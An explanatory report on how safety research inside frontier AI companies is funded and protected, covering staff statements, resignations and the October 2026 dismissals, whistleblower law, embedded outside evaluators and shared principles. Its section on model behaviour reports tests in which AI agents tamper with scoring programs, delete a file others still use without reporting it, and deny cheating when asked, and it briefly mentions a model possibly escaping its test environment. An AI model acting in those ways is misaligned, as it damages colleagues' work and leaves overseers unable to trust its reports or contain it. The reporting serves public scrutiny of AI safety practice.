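The break-in or the threshold best explains most of what changed inside OpenAI in August. The statement probably had more effect on what companies said in public. OpenAI adopted the word "pacing" for its own measures, and Pachocki repeated the call for coordination tools when he presented those measures to reporters. Anthropic cited the statement in its August post and promised to say how it would contribute. But other causes are hard to rule out here too. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) had reported on 16 July that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all wanted frontier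 AI regulated. Amodei's September essay also followed a much-publicised resignation at his company.

A company can shift a lot of resources without a joint statement or a public break-in, as Anthropic did in the spring. Anthropic's security team acted because models were becoming more capable and the company was using many more AI agents. The shift was temporary, and most teams had finished the work by early summer.

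### Evidence that would separate the causes

Internal records would help most. Dated messages or minutes could show when OpenAI's leaders decided on each measure, whether they had seen a draft of the statement by then, and which reasons they discussed. An outside assessor could check these records without publishing confidential details.

Personnel records could test Freedman's explanation by showing how many researchers had told managers they might leave, whether those researchers asked for a pause, and whether resignations fell after OpenAI announced one. If hardly any had said they might leave, bargaining power probably played little part.

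Comparing teams within a company would also help. If leaders gave more computing power to safety teams whose members had mostly signed than to similar teams with few signatories, that would suggest staff pressure mattered, because all the teams experienced the same break-in and worked under the same rules. The comparison would have to allow for the possibility that teams working on the most urgent problems had more signatories to begin with.

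If a company later responds to a similar break-in with similar pauses, and its staff haven't organised, the July statement probably wasn't necessary. Staff could also make their influence easier to detect by asking for something specific. A break-in might lead any company to improve its monitoring, but it's unlikely to make one reserve exactly 10% of its research computing for safety by a given date. If staff asked for that and the company agreed, their request would be the obvious explanation.

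## Staying, leaving and being dismissed

An employee whose requests for safety research keep failing can stay and try again, or resign and perhaps explain why in public. People who worry about AI disagree about which does more good, mainly because they disagree about how much a few employees can change from inside. The company can also dismiss the employee, as OpenAI did with three safety researchers in autumn 2026.

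### The case for staying

In early 2025 a safety researcher described a company that is racing to build powerful AI and talks about the danger that its systems might work against it, but does little to reduce that danger. Ten people there take the danger seriously. Like many startups, the company lets staff start projects without asking much permission, so the ten can add safety measures as long as the company finds it easier to tolerate them than to fire them. For example, they might monitor how colleagues use the company's models. If they resigned, perhaps nobody would do this work.

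This researcher usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, though the advice depends on their skills. It doesn't extend to Anthropic, where many others would probably put reasonable safety measures in place, so each extra person adds less.

A critic who drew on experience at Google replied that almost every useful measure disrupts other people's work. The ten would have to pester busy colleagues for information and change systems that barely work. The critic thought they could probably still monitor the company's own use of its models, as long as the checks ran afterwards and didn't delay anyone.

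The two sides also disagreed about what share of the company's computing power the ten would get. If the company has 1,000 researchers, the ten are 1% of them. One supporter thought they might get 3% of the computing power, because much of what they want is easy to justify on other grounds. The critic guessed 0.3%, because the company would value their work less than its other research, but thought even this would be enough for useful safety work.

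Suppose the company has as much computing capacity as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and uses half of it for research. Then 0.3% of that half would be about 2,600 H100 chips, or 260 for each of the ten. An Anthropic fellow's computing allowance is enough to rent about eight. Even on the pessimistic estimate, insiders could run experiments that most outsiders can't afford.

The case for staying therefore assumes that a few employees can get things done without their leaders' support. Even OpenAI's Superalignment team, which a co-founder helped to lead, reportedly got only 1–2% of the company's computing power. Ten people without such a leader would be unlikely to get even 1%. The critic who guessed 0.3% also thought ten well-chosen people might achieve something, but ten safety researchers picked at random probably wouldn't.

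### The case against working there at all

Some people think that safety staff do more harm than good by making their employers look responsible. One such critic complained to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, about its listing of jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic. On this view, the companies are scaling up their models too fast for safety research to keep up, so the jobs are close to ceremonial. The companies can still point to their alignment work to fend off strict rules and to attract idealistic engineers, who may then help make the models more capable.

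The critic assumes that regulators and job applicants trust a company more because it employs safety researchers, and that this trust does more harm than the research does good. Both assumptions are plausible, but the critic offered no measurements to support them.

Someone who disagreed said even a ceremonial post can be useful. Researchers who eat lunch every day with a worried colleague may take the danger more seriously. Insiders can also keep a record of ignored warnings, and only they can blow the whistle. The critic accepted that whistleblowing would change the balance, but asked when these employees would start if they hadn't already.

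80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially updated in August 2024) answers "it's complicated". It recommends some jobs in safety research, information security and safety policy, but advises against most work that mainly speeds up the development of the most powerful systems, such as training larger models. It also asks readers to judge how responsible each company is and to be willing to leave if they come to think their work is harmful.

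80,000 Hours doesn't think that wanting to influence a company's culture should be a big reason to take a job there. Internal complaints and resignations often make no difference, and people tend to absorb their colleagues' views. High pay that rises with time served also keeps some people in their jobs longer than they think they should.

The effect of a safety researcher leaving a company depends heavily on who, if anyone, replaces her. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she completes four useful safety projects a year at the company and could complete two outside it. If her replacement completes three, the total rises by one project a year, but if the company leaves her post empty, the total falls by two.

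### What happened when people left OpenAI

OpenAI has often closed a safety team around the time its leader left or changed jobs. The table shows three cases from The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

| Team | Closed | What happened to its leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left |
| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Miles Brundage resigned |
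| Mission Alignment | February 2026, after 16 months | Joshua Achiam became "chief futurist" |

Achiam had also left by August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its new vice president of research and safety, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, left. Mark Chen told staff the change would bring safety work into decisions about models earlier and more directly. Critics thought a team inside the research department would find it harder to delay a product. Both could be right, since safety staff might have more influence on how researchers build a model but less on whether the company releases it.

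Safety research often lost its resources before staff left, so their departures were not always the cause. OpenAI had refused the Superalignment team's requests for computing power well before Leike resigned. When he resigned, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Heidecke left after the merger. Criddle (2026), in *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, reports a similar sequence in research more generally. Ten current and former employees said that the company had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT, and that senior staff had left as a result.

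Several people left because of limits on what they could publish. Brundage led a team that thought about how OpenAI and society should prepare for AGI. Fortune (2024) reports that he said the company had increasingly limited his research, and that people often dismiss warnings from industry as hype. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained more say in which research on AGI risks was fit to publish. Windows Central reports that the economist Tom Cunningham told colleagues his team was becoming an advocacy arm for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, rejected the criticism in a memo.

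Many safety staff leave without protesting. The researcher who made the case for staying had talked to many of them, and most had found the job unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. One former OpenAI researcher said that distrust of the company's leaders played a large part in his decision to leave, but that its safety policies did not.

People who leave can take their influence to another company. Leike joined Anthropic in 2024. According to AIWI, so did William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, two former OpenAI employees who had signed that year's "right to warn" letter. Neel Nanda signed it while working at Google DeepMind, where he still leads interpretability research. Signing a critical letter didn't end these three signers' careers, although people whose careers did suffer would be harder to find.

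None of these departures is known to have led the company to give safety research more staff or computing power. The clearest gain was a change in the rules for leaving. OpenAI had used departing employees' shares to press them into lifelong promises not to criticise the company, and the agreements forbade them to mention the promise. Kokotajlo refused to sign in 2024, putting nearly $2 million of shares at risk. OpenAI dropped the practice that May after a public outcry. The term was secret, specific and embarrassing, so the company could repair the damage quickly by removing it. The public would find it much harder to see a shortage of chips for safety experiments.

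### What former insiders said in public

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention than any of these. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. Giving them up makes it less likely that he was exaggerating the power of AI in order to raise Anthropic's value, though he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

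On 5 October he testified voluntarily to the New York City Council. He said it was "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. He also said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*).

Coxon's best-known statements are a forecast and a description of the industry, though news reports often call him a whistleblower. He had told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared it would under pressure. His testimony is therefore good evidence of how worried some staff are, but weak evidence that Anthropic broke its own rules. Four months is also a short time to learn how a large company makes decisions.

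Within days of his resignation, the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, according to WGAU's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Some of them had been moving toward that position since July, so his resignation may have affected the timing of their statements more than their views.

Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told the council that while still at the company he sent its leader, Demis Hassabis, 25 pages of suggested conditions for a Google deal with the Pentagon and ways to oversee the work. By Turner's account, which Stan reports, Google signed the deal before its senior policy staff had finished studying them.

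### The dismissals of October 2026

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can still tell what a model is doing from its written reasoning, and both took part in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing", which the employees' July statement made popular.

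OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). It called the matter a breach of trust and, Chan reports, denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but that it didn't publish the details.

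The researchers replied on 8 October in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). The table combines the letter with their social media posts.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | He was the technical contact for METR, and the company was still writing the relevant policies |
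| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported the accidental click within minutes |
| Balesni | Not stated in the letter | He removed sensitive details before sharing material, and kept his managers informed |

Balesni's work involved talking to other companies about commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests.

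Early reports said all three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Wang's account of her dismissal doesn't match this. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The three denied being the source of a September article in The Information about a technique used in the Astra model. They said the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

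Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and that its stated reasons concerned sensitive information. The public doesn't know exactly what information was involved, who received it, or what the written rules said at the time. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Korbak could have broken a rule while acting in good faith and within his job as he understood it, and OpenAI could have enforced a real rule selectively against people whose work was inconvenient. To establish what happened, an investigator would need the policies, the messages, and records of how OpenAI treated other staff who did the same things.

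OpenAI has a good reason to enforce such rules. Details of its infrastructure could help a thief or a competitor, and it can hardly give outside assessors more access if it can't control what they receive. But dismissing people without a public explanation leaves colleagues to guess which conversations are safe to have.

The letter made three recommendations:

1. OpenAI should keep its promise to bring outside safety auditors into the company, and should not use the dismissals as an excuse to limit their access.
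2. It should preserve people's ability to monitor its frontier models. As long as safety depends on monitoring, it should not go ahead with developments that make monitoring harder.
3. It should publicly support open discussion between its safety researchers and outsiders, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

OpenAI has since acted on the first. The embedded assessors it announced in November include METR and Apollo Research, which Balesni had helped to start. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. That has not happened so far, although the assessors' access still depends on terms agreed with the company.

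The effect on remaining staff is unclear. Korbak and colleagues, who probably still had friends at the company, wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, but they were also defending their own conduct. Better evidence of fear would be a fall in the number of concerns that staff raise internally, or a larger share of anonymous signatures on the next employees' letter.

Two earlier dismissals at OpenAI led to similar disputes. The company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, and he said it had objected to his sharing a safety planning document with three outside researchers. thezvi points out in *OpenAI #8* that the details are Aschenbrenner's own account. In early 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according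 to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. In both cases OpenAI held most of the evidence, so outsiders could neither confirm retaliation nor rule it out.

### What the law protects

American law mostly protects employees who report that someone has broken the law, but many of the dangers that worry safety researchers don't involve lawbreaking. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has long banned retaliation against employees who report violations to a government agency or inside their company. Employers there also can't adopt policies that prevent such reports, as LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) explains.

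A newer California law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and protects warnings about some dangers even when no other law is broken. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that it protects these warnings only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed whom the law protects. The final version covers employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who notices a danger might not be protected.

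SB 53 also requires the largest frontier developers to let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee on its investigation every month, and must normally inform its directors every quarter. An anonymous channel is less useful to someone in a small team, because managers may recognise who could have known the facts.

The table shows roughly how an employee in California stands under the two laws.

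| Whom the employee tells | A broken law | A legal but serious danger |
|---|---|---|
| A manager, an internal channel or the government | Protected | Protected only for catastrophic risks, and only for some safety staff |
| An outside safety group | Generally unprotected | Generally unprotected |
| The press | Generally unprotected | Generally unprotected |

Korbak's conversations with METR would fall in the second row. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a group that studies AI law, wrote on social media that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations, and that there probably shouldn't be one. He withheld judgement on whether OpenAI had been right to dismiss the three. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said it looked as if the company was firing whistleblowers and that he would demand an explanation.

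Proposals in Congress would protect more reports of dangers that are neither illegal nor catastrophic. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. The protection would apply even to people who had signed non-disclosure agreements, according to Senator Chris Coons's office (2025). In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and extended it to contractors. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also has a whistleblower section. All three were still proposals in late August.

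Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face break-in to show what Grassley's bill would change. Suppose an employee had seen beforehand that the model might escape its test environment, and had warned a government body. It is unclear whether current law would have protected them, because they might not have been able to name a law that OpenAI was breaking. Under the bill, a reasonable belief in the danger would be enough for protection.

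The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to set up internal reporting channels. It also protects some people who go public, for instance when they have already reported a breach and nobody has acted, or when the public is in imminent danger. Since August 2026 the directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. But most frontier researchers work in California or London, where EU law doesn't apply. British law protects some reports of danger to health or safety.

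Since 2022 California has barred employers from using severance agreements to stop people from describing workplace conduct that they reasonably believe was unlawful. The rule does not cover criticism of decisions that are risky but legal. OpenAI's 2024 policy change gave its former staff more freedom to make such criticism, but a promise not to criticise a company is separate from a duty to keep its secrets. A former employee can usually say that a company neglects safety, but may still be sued for publishing the internal figures that would prove it.

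For current staff who deal with outside assessors, written permission may offer more protection than any of these laws. If a manager approves in advance what an employee may share and with whom, both sides can check the record later. The clear rules that the three researchers requested would make such permission routine. In the meantime, staff with concerns can approach politicians. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reports that before the New York hearing, the council's speaker, Julie Menin, invited current and former employees to come forward publicly or in confidence.

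## Whether shared safety and Responsible AI principles secure support

A written principle can stay in force after a safety researcher or sympathetic executive leaves, even if their successor doesn't share their beliefs. If every frontier company has adopted the same principle, a new executive may be embarrassed to drop it and has less reason to, because competitors carry the same burden. But companies that publish similar principles can follow different procedures, and even those with similar procedures can build models that behave very differently.

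### What companies promise

AI principles already resembled one another before ChatGPT. In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena reviewed 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, about a fifth of them from companies. A year later Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard reviewed 36 prominent documents. The table pairs the most similar themes from the two reviews.

| Theme | Share of 84 documents (Jobin) | Share of 36 documents (Fjeld) |
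|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 94% |
| Fairness | 81% | 100% |
| Responsibility or accountability | 71% | 97% |
| Avoiding harm, or safety and security | 71% | 81% |
| Privacy | 56% | 97% |

Fjeld's percentages are higher partly because her team chose well-known documents and defined the themes broadly, so the difference doesn't show that principles converged within a year. Jobin and colleagues also found that documents using the same word differed on what it meant and who should act on it. One company might keep a promise of "transparency" by publishing its test results, and another by telling users they are talking to a machine.

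The most common principles don't necessarily get the most attention in practice. The 25 software practitioners interviewed for *Responsible AI in the Software Industry* (2025) often dealt with fairness, inclusiveness and reliability, but paid less attention to accountability and to transparency, the most common principle in Jobin's review. This may be because engineers find it easier to test a model for errors than to decide who is accountable for them.

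Sixteen companies made more specific promises about safety in May 2024, when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai). All sixteen agreed to define what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. They also promised to assign "sufficient resources" to this work, but each company decides what is sufficient.

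### Published safety frameworks

The Seoul signatories also promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out which model capabilities require which safeguards. METR compared the frameworks of a dozen companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (last updated December 2025). The frameworks have a similar structure. A company lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and tests its models for them. If a model comes close to having one of these abilities, the company has to protect it better against theft and misuse before going further.

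The policies are similar partly because companies borrowed from the same source. OpenAI acknowledges that its approach draws on METR's original proposal for them. The law is another reason, since OpenAI now uses one framework to cover both catastrophic risks under California's SB 53 and "systemic" risks under the EU's AI Act.

SB 53 gives these frameworks some protection from changes in staff. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. A new executive who quietly ignored the rules would be breaking the law. But someone with enough authority can still change the framework, as long as the company publishes the new version and explains why.

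The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more explicit about resources. Companies that sign its safety chapter must give the people who manage serious risks appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. This covers most of what a safety team negotiates for, but the code sets no amounts, and a company could comply by devoting all of these resources to its current models.

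OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Yet Meta joined Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in giving METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the exercise. A company's refusal to sign a document therefore doesn't reliably predict what it will let outsiders examine.

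### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman went further, and each promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Anthropic and OpenAI have since carried out the promise very differently.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff members company laptops, office space and internal tools. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the tools are roughly those Anthropic's own risk teams use, and that Anthropic encourages employees to talk to the evaluators as they would to colleagues.

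OpenAI made narrower agreements with four organisations in November. Apollo Research will study whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will examine OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not "employee-like".

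The other two are METR, which will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
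| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Contact with employees | Encouraged | Pre-approved employees, with OpenAI told before substantive talks with others | Not set out in the announcement |
| What the company can have removed from reports | Preset categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
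| Other limits on publishing | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI must confirm what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the assessor can say about removals | Whether they were justified | How they affect the conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

The limit on Transluce's results matters because frontier companies often use their most advanced models internally before releasing them. Transluce will give its complete findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can act on them. Transluce can also publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It takes no money from OpenAI, but OpenAI provides computing, equipment and workspace for the pilot.

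Anthropic's written terms are more generous, but it can still redact enough to leave readers with little evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say that important evidence was missing, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

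For that assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it had described three weeks earlier, which covered only preset categories. METR may have done the work under a separate agreement. If the broad right still applies, the two companies' redaction rules differ less than they appear to in the table.

Critics of OpenAI's programme focused on the assessors' limited access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. Talking to employees helps evaluators find what they have missed. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise"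 that the company was now quietly abandoning.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It has agreed with Transluce to aim for a fuller assessment in early 2027. Outside evaluators had much less access to OpenAI a year ago, so the programme can be an improvement and still fall short of what Altman promised.

A vague commitment shared by the whole industry can make it easier for a company to retreat from a specific one of its own, as it did for OpenAI. Both companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies pledged in the Accord to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. As Mowshowitz points out, OpenAI presented its programme as meeting the Accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

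Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that even full access would not make METR a real check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Anthropic could also end METR's access at any time. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have government backing.

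METR published how much Anthropic had redacted, which suggests that METR's staff can be candid about a company where they have friends. But their candor doesn't answer the objection about authority. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions.

The agreements don't include checks of a safety team's budget, but assessors could still make that budget harder to cut. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to check whether teams follow the conditions in its safety cases. Suppose a safety case depends on 20 people investigating alerts within 30 minutes. If a new executive moved half of them to product work, an assessor could report that the company no longer met its own conditions. This would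 protect the staff a safety case depends on, but not researchers working on problems that no current safety case covers.

### How the models behave

Tests published in December 2026 show that models from companies with shared principles don't behave about equally well, which suggests that the principles don't make the companies equally careful. The security company Gray Swan measured how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. In one case, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and never reported it.

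Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives each model's average rate of cheating across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agents worked in 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The table combines the tracker's figures with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

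| Model | Company | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

All four companies signed the Seoul commitments and published safety frameworks. Nvidia joined the commitments later and also published a framework, but its open model was among the worst performers too. Signing evidently doesn't ensure good behaviour on this test. Google built its three models under the same company principles, yet they differ by a factor of almost eight. How a company trains a particular model seems to matter far more than which principles it has signed.

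However, the test does not directly measure whether companies comply with their frameworks, which are mainly about catastrophic risks. A company could follow its framework exactly and still sell an agent that cheats on office tasks. A low rate also doesn't show how much a company spends on safety research, although better training methods probably explain part of the low rate.

The good results are also recent. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on hacking tasks and caught all of them cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) adds that most didn't acknowledge it when asked. Hacking tasks may lead to more cheating than ordinary ones, so the two sets of results don't show how much models improved between July and December.

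An index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, covers more of what companies do. In December 2025, it gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. The ranking resembles Gray Swan's from a year earlier. But the index gives heavy weight to published policies and disclosures, so a company can raise its grade by publishing more without making its models safer.

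### When companies change their principles

Companies can keep principles for years and then drop them when competition changes. Google pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons. In February 2025 it dropped that pledge and the rest of its list of uses it would not pursue, which had also ruled out surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis and another senior executive, James Manyika, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

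OpenAI had already dropped its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta had opened its models to American defence agencies that November. By 2025 Google's pledge was stricter than its competitors' rules, so dropping it made the companies' policies more alike. Companies that align their policies with each other can therefore weaken a principle as well as protect it.

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced that unconditional promise with a commitment to delay only in narrower circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

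The same revision introduced regular risk reports. METR (2026) reviewed the first report's section on automated AI research, then updated its review in anticipation of changes Anthropic would make to the public version. Anthropic gave up a strict promise that it might not have kept under pressure, and began publishing reports that outsiders can criticise and sometimes get changed.

The old promise, though, gave even an executive who cared only about capabilities a reason to fund the safety researchers developing safeguards, because missing safeguards would stop the next training run. A risk report gives that executive less reason to fund them, since the company can admit that a risk remains and keep training.

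Some frameworks, like OpenAI's, let a company lower its safeguards if a competitor does without them. The case for such clauses is that the only company keeping expensive safeguards may lose its customers without making the world safer, and might then abandon its framework altogether. OpenAI's clause still requires the company to stay more protective than the competitor.

Still, if many companies adopt such clauses, the least careful one gains influence over the rest. Suppose three companies each spend $100 million on safeguards for a dangerous kind of model, and a fourth releases one after spending $20 million. If spending were a good measure of protection, each of the other three could cut its spending to just over $20 million and still comply with a clause like OpenAI's, provided that overall risk didn't meaningfully rise.

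### Do principles attract money or replace it?

Insiders with little power can cite a principle to support their case, as Responsible AI staff have found with their companies' official values. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed likewise cited its promise of embedded auditors in their open letter. OpenAI announced its assessors the following month, although it may have planned to do so anyway.

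The best example of a rule outlasting the people behind it is the one that made OpenAI slow its Astra model in August 2026. By then, many of the safety leaders who were at OpenAI when it first published its framework in 2023 had left. A specific test result triggered the rule, so nobody had to persuade the company again that safety mattered. But the rule did not entitle any research team to more computing power.

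Sceptics suspect that a vague principle lets a company look responsible without paying for anything. The decoupling that Responsible AI staff described in interviews is consistent with this. But nobody appears to have measured whether companies with principles spend less than they otherwise would, which would be needed to show that principles replace spending.

*The Role of Ethical Principles in AI Startups*, a study by researchers at New York University's Stern School of Business and Boston University, offers some indirect evidence. It surveyed about 370 AI startups with fewer than 500 employees, roughly 8% of the 4,593 contacted. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, 58% of those that replied had an AI ethics policy, but 40% had never applied theirs in a way that required a sacrifice, such as discarding data or turning down a sale.

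Having a policy did not predict how much funding a startup raised. The researchers reasoned that a startup can copy a policy from another company's website and ignore it, so investors learn little from it. Actions such as training staff about bias, consulting an ethics expert or paying for more representative data are harder to fake. Startups that had taken only one such action had little funding advantage, but those that had taken three or more had raised significantly more.

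The funding may have come first, because a startup with more money can afford more of these actions. Startups that cared about ethics were also probably more likely to answer the survey. Still, startups with a policy were more likely to take the costly actions, even after the researchers controlled for size, region and earlier funding. This is evidence against the idea that policies usually replace spending, at least in small companies. The policies may not have caused the actions, though, since founders who care about ethics would tend to want both.

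A principle would directly protect a safety team's resources only if it set an amount. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a 2023 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, called on major technology companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. No frontier company is known to have adopted that figure, and neither the Seoul commitments nor the EU code sets a minimum budget, headcount or share of computing power.

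OpenAI came closest to committing a fixed share in 2023, when it promised computing power to its Superalignment team, but the company could decide when to deliver it. More recently, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation.

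Anthropic's share would average $200 million a year, about 1% of its spending on computing and infrastructure at the early 2026 rate. But this money is expected rather than promised, and it is for evaluation, not safety research in general. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has its own reasons to want evaluations that reassure customers.

A fixed share would matter most when a company is growing. Suppose a safety team uses 3,000 of a company's 60,000 research chips, or 5%. The executive who arranged this leaves, and two years later the company has 240,000 research chips. If the rule promises only "sufficient" resources, the new executive could leave the team with 3,000 chips, now 1.25% of the total, and claim that this was enough. A rule reserving 5% would give the team 12,000.

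The executive could still treat the 5% as a maximum, or try to redefine what counts toward it. The rule would therefore need to require board approval for any change. An embedded assessor could check the figure each quarter, even after the people who argued for the rule had left.
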